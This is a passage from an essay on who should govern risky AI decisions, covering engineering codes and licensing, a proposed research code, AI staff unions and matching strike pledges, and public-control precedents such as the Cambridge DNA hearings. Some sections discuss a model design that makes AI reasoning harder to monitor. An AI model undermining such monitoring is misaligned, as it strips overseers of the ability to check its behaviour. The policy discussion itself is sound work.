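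The ASCE's disciplinary committee objected that the draft was full of ambiguous phrases and "difficult to enforce". It said it could not have investigated some of its existing cases under the new rules. The board changed one clause and otherwise accepted the risk, so the society gained a clear statement of the duty to the public but lost some of its ability to punish violations.

At the IEEE, reformers inside the society had more influence. More than 80% of its members voted in 1972 to add professional activities to its purposes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, and a new code followed in 1974. (Luegenbiehl and Davis date it to 1979, but the IEEE's own list gives 1974.) Tang and Nieusma (2015), in *Institutionalizing Ethics*, credit much of the code to the engineer Stephen Unger and a committee on the social effects of technology. The board left out a clause Unger wanted, calling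 on engineers to use their skills for ends they judged good for humanity. In November 1977 the directors voted 15–5 to shelve two proposals for putting the code into practice, as Unger (1977) reported in *Implementing the IEEE code of ethics*.

The guidelines published with the ECPD's revised code came close to what Leverich had asked for a century earlier. Engineers could not approve plans that were unsafe for the public. If someone overruled an engineer's judgement in a way that endangered the public, the engineer had to warn the client or employer of the consequences and notify "other proper authority". Leverich had wanted the engineer to stop work instead.

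### Licensing

Licensing strengthens the case for reform through codes because it adds a penalty that an employer cannot cancel. A state board grants the licence and can take it away, and some work legally requires a licensed engineer's approval. If managers overrule that engineer, they have to find another who is willing to sign and who would also be risking their livelihood. According to Decatur Professional Development (2025), a training company, Wyoming passed the first state licensing law in 1907 and Montana the last in 1947.

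Licensing can benefit engineers as well as the public. When young engineers first asked for it, Newell and other older engineers resisted because they saw it as a way to raise pay by cutting the supply of engineers. The association later adopted licensing as part of its campaign for its members' material welfare. Luegenbiehl and Davis point out, however, that most American engineers have no licence, largely because state laws exempt much of the work that engineers do for manufacturers.

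Software engineers also argued about this in the 1990s. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) had adopted guidelines on professional conduct as early as 1966, as *The history of digital ethics* (2025) records, and it worked with the IEEE's Computer Society to define software engineering as a profession. The two societies approved the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, which says engineers should pass software only if they have a "well-founded belief that it is safe". Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998.

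In 1999 the ACM's governing council opposed licensing software engineers, and the society withdrew from its joint work with the Computer Society because that work had become so closely tied to licensing. The council called licensing premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable. It thought that people would take a licence as a promise that its holder could produce dependable systems, and that nobody yet knew enough to make that promise. There also seems to have been little demand for licences, since a national licensing exam for software engineers that began in 2013 attracted 81 candidates in five sittings and ended in 2019.

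The council's argument is strong against testing competence, and it applies even more strongly to AI, where no exam could show that a candidate knows how to make an advanced model safe. It is weaker against licensing as a way to enforce conduct, because a board can punish an engineer for signing a safety report they believed was false even if the science is immature.

### A code for AI safety research

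Navaie's 2026 proposal avoids the ACM's difficulty by not certifying anything as safe. The Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA) governs the evidence that researchers offer for a claim, so that outsiders can check it and argue with it. It has eight principles:

- Researchers register their plans in advance and release their code, data and models, unless they document a reason to withhold them.
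- They report failures, funding and conflicts of interest.
- They match the strength of a claim to the evidence.
- They get an independent team to try to break any major safety claim.
- They keep datasets and models available in a lasting, documented form.
- They make adversarial testing routine and publish the results.
- They keep a running register of what they do not know.
- They label conjecture as conjecture and appoint people to argue the other side. (The scoring guide describes this principle differently, as stating what a result does and does not imply for decisions.)

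The requirements increase with the stakes. Exploratory work needs little more than honest labelling, but a claim that a company uses to justify releasing a model has to meet all eight. When openness would be dangerous, a committee with at least one outside reviewer decides what to withhold, and its members sign a public record of the decision.

Navaie expects that a company adopting the code alone would bear the burden while its rivals moved faster, and so looks to institutions that can impose it on many researchers at once. Conferences could reject papers that make safety claims without the required evidence. Funders could set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. Regulators could write the requirements into official codes of practice and purchasing rules. Organisers would discourage empty compliance by checking some papers at random and choosing by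 lottery which safety claims outsiders must verify.

So far there is little evidence that the code would work. Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. A second person scored three of them and agreed on 83% of the scores. All four groups of papers got zero on full reporting and on accounting for uncertainty. Navaie writes that independent verification also scored near zero, but its published averages are between 0.75 and 1 in three of the groups. A score of 1 means a team checked its own work well without outside replication. Nobody has tested whether papers with higher scores hold up better.

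Navaie concedes that the code could slow exploratory research, favour rich laboratories that can afford the paperwork, and reward companies that are good at producing convincing but hollow documents. Critics of the field's culture might have a deeper objection, that a strict code could entrench the habits of whoever writes it. Williams, a researcher whose essays Navaie discusses, warns that conformity and deference to high-status people could stifle unusual ideas in alignment research, and wants to rebuild the whole system of producing knowledge.

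The larger practical problem is the code's reach, since a conference has no hold over a company that keeps its work to itself.

### Engineers who take orders

Most engineers are employees, and their managers can overrule them. Newell argued that a doctor or lawyer tells the client what to do, and "ceases to be a professional man the moment he takes orders from an employer". By that test, most of the engineers he wanted to unite were not professionals, and neither was he when he worked at the Reclamation Service. Luegenbiehl and Davis make a similar complaint about the early codes, which seemed to be written for consultants with enough clients to risk losing one.

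Many doctors now work for hospitals, but a hospital manager who overrules a surgeon still needs a licensed surgeon to operate, whereas a technology company can give an engineer's task to anyone it likes. Engineering societies can do little to counter this. An engineer who breaks a code is unlikely to face even a formal reprimand, according to Luegenbiehl and Davis, and one who follows it may lose their job. The NSPE, the society for licensed engineers, advised in one case that an engineer who finds a danger should exhaust every appeal inside the company, tell the employer what they will do next, and then go to the client and the authorities. The advice is sensible, but it leaves the engineer to act alone. From 1965 to 2001, the NSPE also instructed members in its code not to join strikes, according to its *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers*.

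The reformers' best answer is that a code covers people in many companies. Managers who can overrule their own staff cannot rewrite the rules of a society whose members also work for competitors. This gives a code an advantage over company policy, unless managers also run the society, as they did in Newell's day.

### A rule on monitorability

In the test case, reformers would want the IEEE, the ACM and the main AI conferences to adopt a rule forbidding members to approve any design that makes a model's reasoning much harder to monitor unless an independent reviewer has accepted a replacement safeguard. The safety staff could then cite the rule when refusing to sign. Engineers at the rival company would have the same duty, which would weaken the managers' claim that the rival will build the design anyway.

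Somebody would have to define "much harder". OpenAI defended Astra by saying the change was small, and without a threshold any company could make the same defence. The rule would also have the ambiguity that the ASCE's disciplinary committee disliked. Agreeing on a threshold would take time. The electrical engineers needed six years for their first code, and the ASCE took seventeen months to approve a draft that its board already supported. A company could design, train and release several models in that time.

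Navaie's code would help more narrowly, by requiring independent verification if the company publicly claimed that the new model was still safe to monitor and used this claim to justify releasing it. The design itself would not break any rule, so managers could adopt it to save money and say as little as possible about monitoring.

The staff would also need a "proper authority" to notify, but professional societies have no power over an AI company. Even if the rule were clear, managers could move the objectors to other work and give the design to colleagues who never joined a society. To prevent that, the staff would have to persuade those colleagues to refuse as well.

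## The case for organising as employees

Trade unions organise colleagues to refuse work together, and some AI staff now want to try this. They note that managers decide what a company builds, how long it tests a model and when it releases it. Managers can ignore a professional code, but they cannot build much without staff. Employees who withhold their work as a group can therefore bargain over decisions that they could only complain about individually. If the group continues afterwards, it can check whether managers keep the agreement.

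In *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* (May 2026), Columbia Law School professor Kate Andrias made a democratic argument for organising as employees. She thinks that the people who write the code and train the models can see risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public, and that executives and investors should not make the decisions without them. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, took up the subject in November, after an argument over whether worried staff should resign or stay. He was more interested in tactics, mainly in what a small number of researchers could force their employers to do.

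### Why managers might have to listen

In a typical union fight, the employer sacks the organisers and hires replacements, and the staff rely on labour law to stop it. Alexander thinks AI researchers need the law much less, because so few people can do their work. If a dozen of the best threatened to leave, the company would want to negotiate regardless of the law.

He therefore doesn't expect them to seek union recognition, which is an employer's agreement, or legal duty, to bargain with a union that represents a group of staff. American researchers could rely instead on the legal protection for concerted activity, meaning action by two or more employees about their working conditions, with or without a union. They could call themselves a "research council" if "union" sounded too hostile.

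Many safety questions have little to do with working conditions, but Alexander points to several that do, such as protection for whistleblowers, audits and the size of safety teams. He thinks the best one to start with is the automation of AI research. Because automation would eliminate researchers' own jobs, organising around it might attract colleagues who do not worry about catastrophes at all. Staff could also strike over issues unrelated to working conditions, although the company could then legally fire them. Alexander doubts that any company would fire dozens of people who are each worth tens of millions of dollars to it while the national press is watching.

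The evidence that employees have leverage is stronger for some staff than for others. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that Google DeepMind worries so much about losing researchers that it has made no layoffs in years. But Google fired dozens of employees in 2024 after protests against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and OpenAI fired three well-known safety researchers this October despite the bad publicity. Companies most need the staff who make their models more capable. If only the safety team stopped work, the next release might go out slightly sooner. Safety staff who want to bargain by stopping work therefore need the engineers who train the models to join them.

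### Promises and who enforces them

Alexander also argues that a staff organisation would be useful at a company with well-meaning leaders. Companies struggle to make believable promises because nobody inside can enforce them. In September 2026, AI executives' calls for a slower pace led to several safety commitments, including one to hire independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Staff could set a deadline for that hiring, and demand to know how the company divides its computing power or how fast AI is speeding up its own development. If staff would publicly protest a broken promise, an executive can more easily persuade others that the promise is real.

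DeepMind's history illustrates the problem. Lovely recounts in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that its founders sold the company to Google in 2014 after turning down a Facebook offer that would have paid them twice as much. Google had agreed that no military would use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would oversee any artificial general intelligence it built. The board met once, in 2015. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised their pay and that of their staff, and they stayed.

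The founders had the most leverage before they signed and lost much of it afterwards. A standing organisation is supposed to keep that leverage, but the pay rise suggests that an employer can buy it back.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is the most direct attempt so far to build such an organisation across the industry. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the group began as an informal side project to create "stronger safeguards" and to help workers together "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it on 10 September, two days after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. She addressed people who were considering leaving too, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Alexander says the group already supports interested employees and is looking into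 other ways to organise them.

The timing was good, since staff at several companies were already meeting in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Such letters are easy to sign and ignore, which is presumably why organisers wanted something that would last.

### Matching pledges

Alexander's most original proposal answers the excuse that a rival will build a dangerous system anyway. His example is a looped transformer, or model with recurrent depth, the technique at issue in the dispute over Astra. Suppose OpenAI's leaders order staff to build one because Anthropic will otherwise build it first. The OpenAI organisers call their friends in a staff union at Anthropic and ask whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. If they say yes, OpenAI's leaders no longer have to worry that Anthropic will race ahead, and the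 two unions can refuse together.

Some invented numbers make the logic clearer. Let each company's result depend on what it does and on what its rival does, with higher numbers better for the company:

| What the company does | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Builds | 4 | 2 |
| Builds, and its staff strike | 2 | 0 |

Without strikes, each company does better by building, whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 2 against 1), so both build and get 2 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted the government to solve. If a company loses 2 points to a strike when it builds, it does better by holding back, whatever the other does (3 against 2, or 1 against 0). If the staff of both companies would strike, both hold back and get 3 each.

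If the staff of only one company would strike, that company holds back, its rival builds, and the first company's payoff is 1. Employees usually want their own company to do well, so few would pledge to strike on those terms. They have more reason to pledge if their counterparts do the same. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a similar pledge for individual researchers, who would have to halt work only if a set condition is met. The number of signatures might influence the public even before then, because signers would be offering to make a personal sacrifice.

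The pledges also help with verification, which Pachocki's proposal for a limit on perplexity left open. Engineers know what their own employer is building, so each group only has to watch its own company. A strike would be public, so nobody needs to pass design secrets to a rival.

But the table assumes that enough engineers would be willing to carry out the threat. Alexander also concedes that companies other than these two, such as Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek, could still build the looped transformer. He therefore expects the main benefit to be a standard that others might adopt, or a first draft of an agreement that governments could extend.

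Executives who made the same deal directly would run a greater risk under competition law, though Alexander admits that his example may be on the edge of what labour law permits. He would welcome such deals anyway, partly because artificial general intelligence might arrive before a court case was decided. That is a poor argument for people who complain that companies break rules, because an organisation that wants to enforce promises will need a reputation for keeping to rules itself.

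### Leverage that may not last

Everyone who makes this case thinks time is short. Lovely describes AI researchers as people with extraordinary power who spend their days trying to make themselves obsolete, and expects their leverage to disappear before everyone else's. Alexander thinks self-improving AI could start to replace them as early as 2027. DeepMind organisers told Steinhorn they want a union before companies can claim that software can do the researchers' jobs.

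The claim is plausible, since the leading companies themselves say they may be close to automating AI research. A strike works by stopping production, and it stops less if the company's models can keep running experiments. Even partial replacement would matter, because if a company could keep going at half speed for three months without the strikers, its managers could wait them out.

The few people who still supervised the automated research might be even harder to replace than researchers are now. But a company can pay a few people very well and choose them for their loyalty, so this gives organisers little reassurance.

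Time pressure also affects the choice of method. A group that relies on concerted activity can start with two people, while a union that wants legal recognition may need many months. Andrias notes that American employers can delay recognition for months or years with legal challenges, and that the penalties for illegally firing organisers are close to nonexistent. If Alexander's date is right, employees who take the slower route might win recognition only after losing most of their bargaining power.

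### Why engineers stayed out of unions

American engineers faced a similar choice in the twentieth century, and most decided against unions. The NSPE, which was against unions from its founding in 1934, was their most determined opponent. In 1935 Congress gave most private-sector employees the right to unionise and made employers bargain with their unions. The federal labour board decided which employees belonged in the same bargaining group, and it could group engineers with technicians or production workers who outnumbered them.

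The NSPE lobbied for separate treatment and got it in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. Under that law, the board may not put professionals in a mixed group unless most of them vote for it. The society also used its code and ethics rulings against strikes.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) had objections to unions that had some merit. In a mixed union, engineers could be bound by a contract, or called out on strike, by people who did different work. Union contracts often tied pay to job grade and seniority, whereas professionals expected to advance on merit. The NSPE also held that engineers owed duties to the public and their employer that no union vote could set aside. On this view, an engineer who walked out of a power station because colleagues had voted to strike would be putting them ahead of the people who depended on the station.

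Only the last of these reasons concerns the public, and it can justify a strike as well as forbid one. An engineer has to stay at a power station to keep it safe, but may have to stop work to prevent a dangerous dam from being built. The NSPE's rule against strikes did not distinguish between these cases. In practice it favoured the employer, and it fitted business professionalism, the view that a good engineer serves the employer's interest and that union membership is unprofessional. This view suited the NSPE members who were employers themselves.

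Union membership among engineers peaked at about 11% in the late 1950s. The NSPE was probably not the main reason it stayed low, because many engineers were well paid and expected to become managers. Technology workers have since had similar reasons not to unionise. Steinhorn traces their stock options back to Hewlett-Packard's incentives in the late 1930s, and gives a current unionisation rate of 3.7% for computer and mathematical occupations. In Tech Policy Press' *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, a Meta worker in London described the attitude of most colleagues until recently as "high pay, chance of layoff, fair deal, I'll take it". Meta then moved thousands of people to AI teams and cut around a tenth of its workforce.

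Andrias accepts that technology workers often side with management, but argues that the same professional culture can turn them against management. Many chose their careers because they believed technology would do good. If their employer builds targeting systems for drones, they feel betrayed in a way that people who came only for the money would not. Business professionalism encourages engineers to identify with the company, so the company risks more when it changes its principles.

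### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Andrias's theory fits the first union drive at a frontier AI company, which began after Google changed its principles. After staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its models for classified work, although more than 600 employees had signed a letter opposing such work.

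Two British unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, had already tried to organise Google's UK staff on more traditional grounds. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cites the mass layoffs of 2023 and calls for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. The unions took that campaign to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides whether a British employer must recognise a union. The committee published its decisions in November 2025, and in May 2026 Google still recognised no union in Britain.

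The DeepMind drive became public on 5 May 2026. The two unions had written to Google asking it to recognise them for at least 1,000 staff attached to DeepMind's London office, and gave it ten working days to reply. The CWU said that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted in favour. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize". Both statements were accurate, because only existing CWU members took part. The union did not say how many there were, so the 98% is weak evidence of what most of the staff wanted.

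Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that staff wanted Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries using its AI, restore the old pledge and create an independent ethics oversight body, much like the one the founders thought they had secured in 2014. They also wanted each employee to have the right to refuse work on moral grounds. Staff were considering "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to improve important products such as Gemini, Google's AI assistant.

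A developer told The National (2026) that two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, had achieved nothing, and that the communications team had given only "non-answers" to questions at company meetings. The developer said staff would now raise their concerns through a union and might take direct action if management ignored them again.

Google's leaders rejected voluntary recognition in a letter of 19 May but offered talks through Acas, the state-funded conciliation service. A spokesperson described the rejected request as one to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) instead emphasised the abandoned pledge, the ethics body and the right of refusal. Reuters (2026) noted that the offer opened a window of 20 working days,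 which the two sides could extend, and so delayed any legal process that might force recognition.

The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff both for and against a union. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, says the result would bind the company and the organisers hope staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will copy them.

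By 1 December the ballot had still not taken place. Steinhorn says the union would represent 1,200 staff and needs more votes for than against. The organisers hope over half the office will vote. Even if they win, they face another argument, because the company maintains that staff may negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts it takes or what technology they work on.

In seven months the drive had won no formal say over military work, but Google gave way on another point that autumn. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had taken part in the union effort, resigned and told the BBC on 21 October that her contract barred her for life from criticising Google. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* reports that dozens of staff joined an internal discussion of the clause. Within two weeks Google had told staff it would not enforce the clause against people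 who left, and had dropped the lifetime restriction from new contracts. By December it was considering changes to existing contracts.

Andreas Kirsch, a colleague of Liguori's, had raised the clause through a formal disclosure in September without result, so publicity seems to have made the difference. The union may have helped indirectly. Employees told Steinhorn that management had grown "timid" about opposing the organisers, though they attributed this largely to the bad press.

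New legislation also led Google to grant union access that persuasion had not secured. In November the company agreed to let another union, Prospect, hold meetings in its offices and contact about 7,000 UK employees, saying it was doing so to comply with a law that had just taken effect. UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees* adds that the deal excludes DeepMind, where a separate arrangement is expected.

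### What a union is for

Google's position on hours and holiday pay applies an old objection, that unions exist to bargain over employment and should not decide what a company makes. A recognised union in Britain can legally insist on bargaining over little more than pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to a wider scope. Alexander acknowledges a similar problem in the United States, where recognised unions have stronger bargaining rights but face closer scrutiny if they pursue causes outside the workplace. This is one reason he prefers informal groups.

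The right to refuse work may be the best way round the difficulty, because it is a term of employment that also affects what the company can build if enough people use it. Hollywood writers and actors, whom Andrias cites, used strikes and bargaining to win rules on how studios could use AI with scripts, voices and likenesses. But they were defending their own livelihoods, and it is harder to know whether staff would give up pay for the sake of strangers. The example of the American Association of Engineers is discouraging, since it shrank when its members' discontent over pay faded.

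Members may also want different things from their union. DeepMind staff organised over Gaza and the Pentagon, but one of them told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI's threat to human survival. A union could fight for both causes. But if management offered to meet only one demand, the union would have to decide which to drop, and the safety researchers might be in the minority.

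Others object to the methods. Google says its culture depends on "respectful, direct dialogue", and many researchers would agree that a laboratory works better when people can argue about evidence without taking sides. A union gives both managers and staff a reason to withhold information. Managers may become less candid with staff who might strike, which would be a loss in a field that depends on people admitting what they do not understand.

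Alexander replies that a group can choose a gentler name and present itself as helping management. This is partly true, but the group's influence still comes from the threat to stop work. The better defence is that DeepMind staff had already tried dialogue, through petitions and questions at meetings, before they turned to a union.

At Anthropic, the obstacle to organising is loyalty. A DeepMind organiser, who is not a neutral source, described Anthropic's staff to Steinhorn as "Dario-pilled", meaning that they believe in Dario Amodei and the company's mission more than staff elsewhere believe in their own leaders and missions. The organiser added that some Anthropic employees were becoming more open to organising, partly because they feared that the company's governance would concentrate power.

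Employees who trust their leaders have less reason to organise against them, but they might still organise to support them. Alexander suggests this for Anthropic's staff, since a matching pledge from them would give Amodei a way to hold back without being undercut. They would be wise to do it while they still trust him. DeepMind's staff started organising in earnest only after the pledge they wanted had gone, so they had to ask for it back.

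### Refusing the design together

Alexander's example of the looped transformer is almost the same as the test case. His advice to the safety staff would therefore be to find colleagues among the engineers who would build the cheaper design, agree that none of them will work on it until managers accept a replacement safeguard, and ask their counterparts at the rival company to make the same pledge.

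Employees would probably have to organise informally. The DeepMind unions first wrote to Google in May and were still waiting for a ballot in December, by which time a company could have trained the model at issue. An informal group could act within days, but it would have weaker legal protection, because monitorability is not obviously a working condition.

It is also uncertain whether enough employees would strike. Only a small minority of the companies' employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", which required only a signature. A strike would need fewer people if they included the engineers who know how to run a large training programme, of whom there may be only a few dozen. But those engineers have usually spent years trying to make models more capable, and many hold shares that would fall in value if a rival got ahead.

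Other employees might also listen to the safety staff and disagree. If their organisation decided by majority vote, it could conclude that the loss of monitorability was small and the savings worth having. The safety staff would then be opposed by their colleagues as well as their managers, and the people at risk if the monitoring failed would have no vote.

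## The case for answering to the affected public

Supporters of public control would give the affected public a vote. They hold that anyone who has to bear a danger has a right to help set its limits, so a profession should not set those limits alone, even if its members are honest and public-spirited.

Advocates of answering to the affected public separate two questions that experts tend to answer together. The first is how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, which specialists are the right people to estimate. The second is whether the benefits justify the risk. That depends on what people value, who gains, and who might be hurt, and training in biology or computing gives nobody the authority to decide it. A surgeon knows far more than the patient about an operation but still needs the patient's consent. Millions of people cannot each sign a consent form, so they need an institution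 to decide for them.

### The Cambridge hearings

In early 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at P3, the second strictest of four levels of containment. Harvard advertised a public meeting about the building work in a local paper's classified section, without mentioning recombinant DNA. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the plan became public. Several Harvard biologists thought the laboratory unsafe, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to watch a university committee review it. A local weekly then ran a cover story, which reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

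Vellucci's supporters lived in industrial East Cambridge, and he had often picked fights with Harvard, once proposing to pave over Harvard Yard for parking. On 23 June, the day the government released the federal guidelines that grew out of Asilomar, he opened a hearing at City Hall. Aidinoff and Kaiser quote him as saying that "no one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake". He asked the dean of Harvard's school of public health how he would feel if the laboratory were in Brookline, the dean's home town, and the dean admitted that he would sympathise with Vellucci.

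The hearing mattered because a city had powers that the NIH lacked. The federal guidelines bound only NIH grantees, and Berger (1978), in *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge*, called them a form of self-regulation devised by scientists for scientists. The NIH could not carry out widespread inspections. Massachusetts law let a city prohibit anything its authorities judged harmful to public health, whoever funded it. Vellucci treated the laboratory as a local health hazard, which moved the decision from an agency that scientists trusted to the city's elected council.

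At a second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three more. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) explains that the moratorium covered only experiments that needed the two strictest levels of containment. The council also voted to set up a citizens' review board.

### A jury of residents

The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the board. In a City of Cambridge letter (1976), he told the council why he had rejected two obvious designs. If he appointed supporters, opponents and some neutral members, the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also expected to struggle to find scientists without a fixed opinion, since a dispute among scientists had caused the problem.

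He therefore chose nine residents. They included a nun who worked for a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a specialist in infectious diseases and a former mayor who ran a business. Another member, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, later wrote a history of the controversy. The city's health commissioner gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, leaving eight voting members.

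The board met twice a week for about four months. It heard 75 hours of testimony from witnesses ranging from NIH officials to laboratory technicians, according to *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977). On some evenings Harvard and MIT researchers explained their experiments, and on others supporters and critics debated rival safety measures. The members acted like a jury and required proof that the research was safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt".

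Krimsky recalled that many of the scientists' assurances rested on analogies, on deductions from evolutionary theory or on "extravagant extrapolations from a narrow data base". Members could notice this without a biology degree by asking what each claim was based on and putting the answer to an expert who disagreed. In its report, the board also saw an advantage in having no researchers as members. Scientists might have worried about colleagues losing grants or leaving the city, but the board said this "empathy factor" never affected its discussions.

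The board recommended letting the P3 research go ahead under stricter rules. Vellucci tried to ban it completely, failed, and then joined a 9–0 vote for the board's version on 7 February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the federal guidelines binding on everyone who used the technique in the city, including companies, and went beyond them:

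- It banned the most hazardous class of experiments, which needed more than P3 containment.
- Every P3 experiment had to use specially weakened bacteria.
- Institutions had to test the altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, look for them in laboratory workers' intestines, and report any unusual illness among the staff.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include technicians and at least one outsider whom the city had approved.
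- A new city committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

If the NIH later relaxed its own rules for an experiment, researchers in Cambridge still needed the city committee's approval to do the same.

### Whether the rules brought the industry

Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Advocates of public control like this outcome because it suggests that strict democratic rules are good for business. Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the ordinance created a business-friendly environment that anchored the industry in the city.

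Scheffler's history of two early companies gives this some support. In 1980 Biogen was looking for its first American laboratory, and one of its investors warned that the local committee would limit what the company could do in Cambridge. An executive looked at neighbouring cities but found no suitable site in one and wary officials in another, and concluded that Cambridge had already had its dispute over the research. The council had accidentally repealed its own rules in 1978, and Biogen helped the city write new ones. The Genetics Institute first tried Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to a meeting, the city seemed ready to prohibit the research, and the company gave up. After a further dispute, this time in Boston, it settled in Cambridge in 1982. Lenders and landlords later asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had its approval.

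This is good evidence that the ordinance affected which side of a city boundary some companies chose, but much weaker evidence that it created the industry. Biogen's American advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, which would have attracted companies anyway. The industry also grew quickly around San Francisco, where Genentech chose its location partly to avoid public demands for regulation. Publicity from Cambridge probably contributed to the alarm that made Somerville so unpredictable, so the ordinance removed an uncertainty that the dispute had helped to cause.

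The rules also hindered researchers. Harvard's biologists had to borrow space in other laboratories until their own was ready. David Baltimore, one of the scientists behind the 1974 moratorium, complained to MIT's provost that Cambridge banned work that the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. But the ordinance did not prevent the industry's growth and probably drew some of it a few miles towards Cambridge.

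### Science for the People

The residents had help from Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that grew out of the protests against the Vietnam War. Its Boston chapter had no representative at Asilomar but sent the participants an open letter arguing that the public had to take part in decisions about the research. In 1976 its MIT members surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others, and drew attention to ordinary failings such as poor safety training and the lack of clean places to eat.

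Bob Park and Scott Thacher, two members of the group, set out its case against expert rule in 1977. They noted that experts disagreed about the hazards. Because much of the evidence was speculative, they thought, each scientist's estimate depended on how optimistic they were about technology and on what they stood to gain. A researcher close to a discovery could expect publications, promotion and perhaps a business, none of which the laboratory's neighbours could expect.

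Park and Thacher then asked how politicians, who do not understand the science either, make decisions about it. Politicians pick experts they find credible, and ordinary people can do the same by asking what an expert has to gain and whose problems the expert has helped solve before. Some scientists openly disliked the idea. Sidney Udenfriend, who sat on the NIH's advisory committee, warned that if non-scientists could question DNA research, "we'll open ourselves up to all kinds of things".

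Judging experts by their interests can mislead, because someone with a stake may still be right. Park and Thacher conceded that politically responsible experts are not necessarily more reliable on the facts. Their method works best when experts disagree in public and listeners can compare the experts' reasons, as in Cambridge.

The group was not fully satisfied with the review board. Park and Thacher pointed out that its independence had depended on a city manager who was willing to choose independent people. The board had also considered only immediate safety, not who would profit from genetic engineering or what they would use it for. Even so, the dissenters got stricter rules than they had won within their own profession. They did this by taking the dispute to a body their seniors did not control and telling its members what to ask.

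### Outsiders in medical research

Medicine has given outsiders a permanent place in two ways, each after a scandal or a crisis. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, even after penicillin had become the standard cure. Press reports ended the study, and in 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act. Since then an institutional review board has had to review federally funded research on people before it starts.

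Under current federal rules, an ethics board must have at least five members, including at least one whose concerns are mainly non-scientific, and it cannot approve a study at a full meeting unless a non-scientist is present. The institution's managers cannot overrule a refusal. Researchers therefore need permission from a body that includes an outsider, and Aidinoff and Kaiser note that this has not stopped research. But the other members can easily outvote one non-scientist, and the institution usually appoints them all. The rules also require boards to ignore the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. An ethics board on this model would protect the volunteers in an AI experiment but would have no say over the AI's release.

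AIDS activists won more influence because they helped design the research. The sociologist Steven Epstein tells their story in *Impure Science* (1996). The protest group ACT UP, founded in New York in 1987, protested at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1988 to demand faster access to new drugs. Some members also taught themselves enough virology and statistics to argue with researchers about drug trials.

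AIDS activists argued that many trials were both cruel and badly designed. Some gave a placebo to people with a fatal disease, and some barred participants from taking other medicines, including ones that prevented a deadly pneumonia. Participants responded by having their pills analysed to find out whether they were taking the placebo, or by sharing pills with one another. This cheating made the results unreliable, so researchers had a scientific reason to listen as well as a moral one.

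The activists, with allies among the scientists, won several changes. Under a scheme called the parallel track, patients who could not join a trial could get certain experimental drugs while the trials continued. Researchers relaxed many of the rules on who could join trials and which other medicines participants could use. In 1991 the FDA approved the drug ddI largely on the evidence of patients' immune-cell counts, without waiting for proof that patients lived longer. From 1990 the federal network that ran AIDS trials opened its meetings to activists and gave patients' representatives seats on its committees. Faster approval meant that doctors knew less about how well the drugs worked, and some activists later asked for larger and longer trials.

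### Proposals for a public say in AI

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving affected communities a veto over military and surveillance uses of AI research. Committees could block the transfer or deployment of a system but could not stop researchers from studying or publishing. The committees could act only on fixed grounds, such as a credible risk of military use or of surveillance aimed at marginalised groups, and their decisions could be appealed. On a committee for surveillance systems, people from the communities under surveillance would have the same power as technical experts. Universities could write the veto into their contracts and funders could require it in their grants, so it would not need a new treaty.

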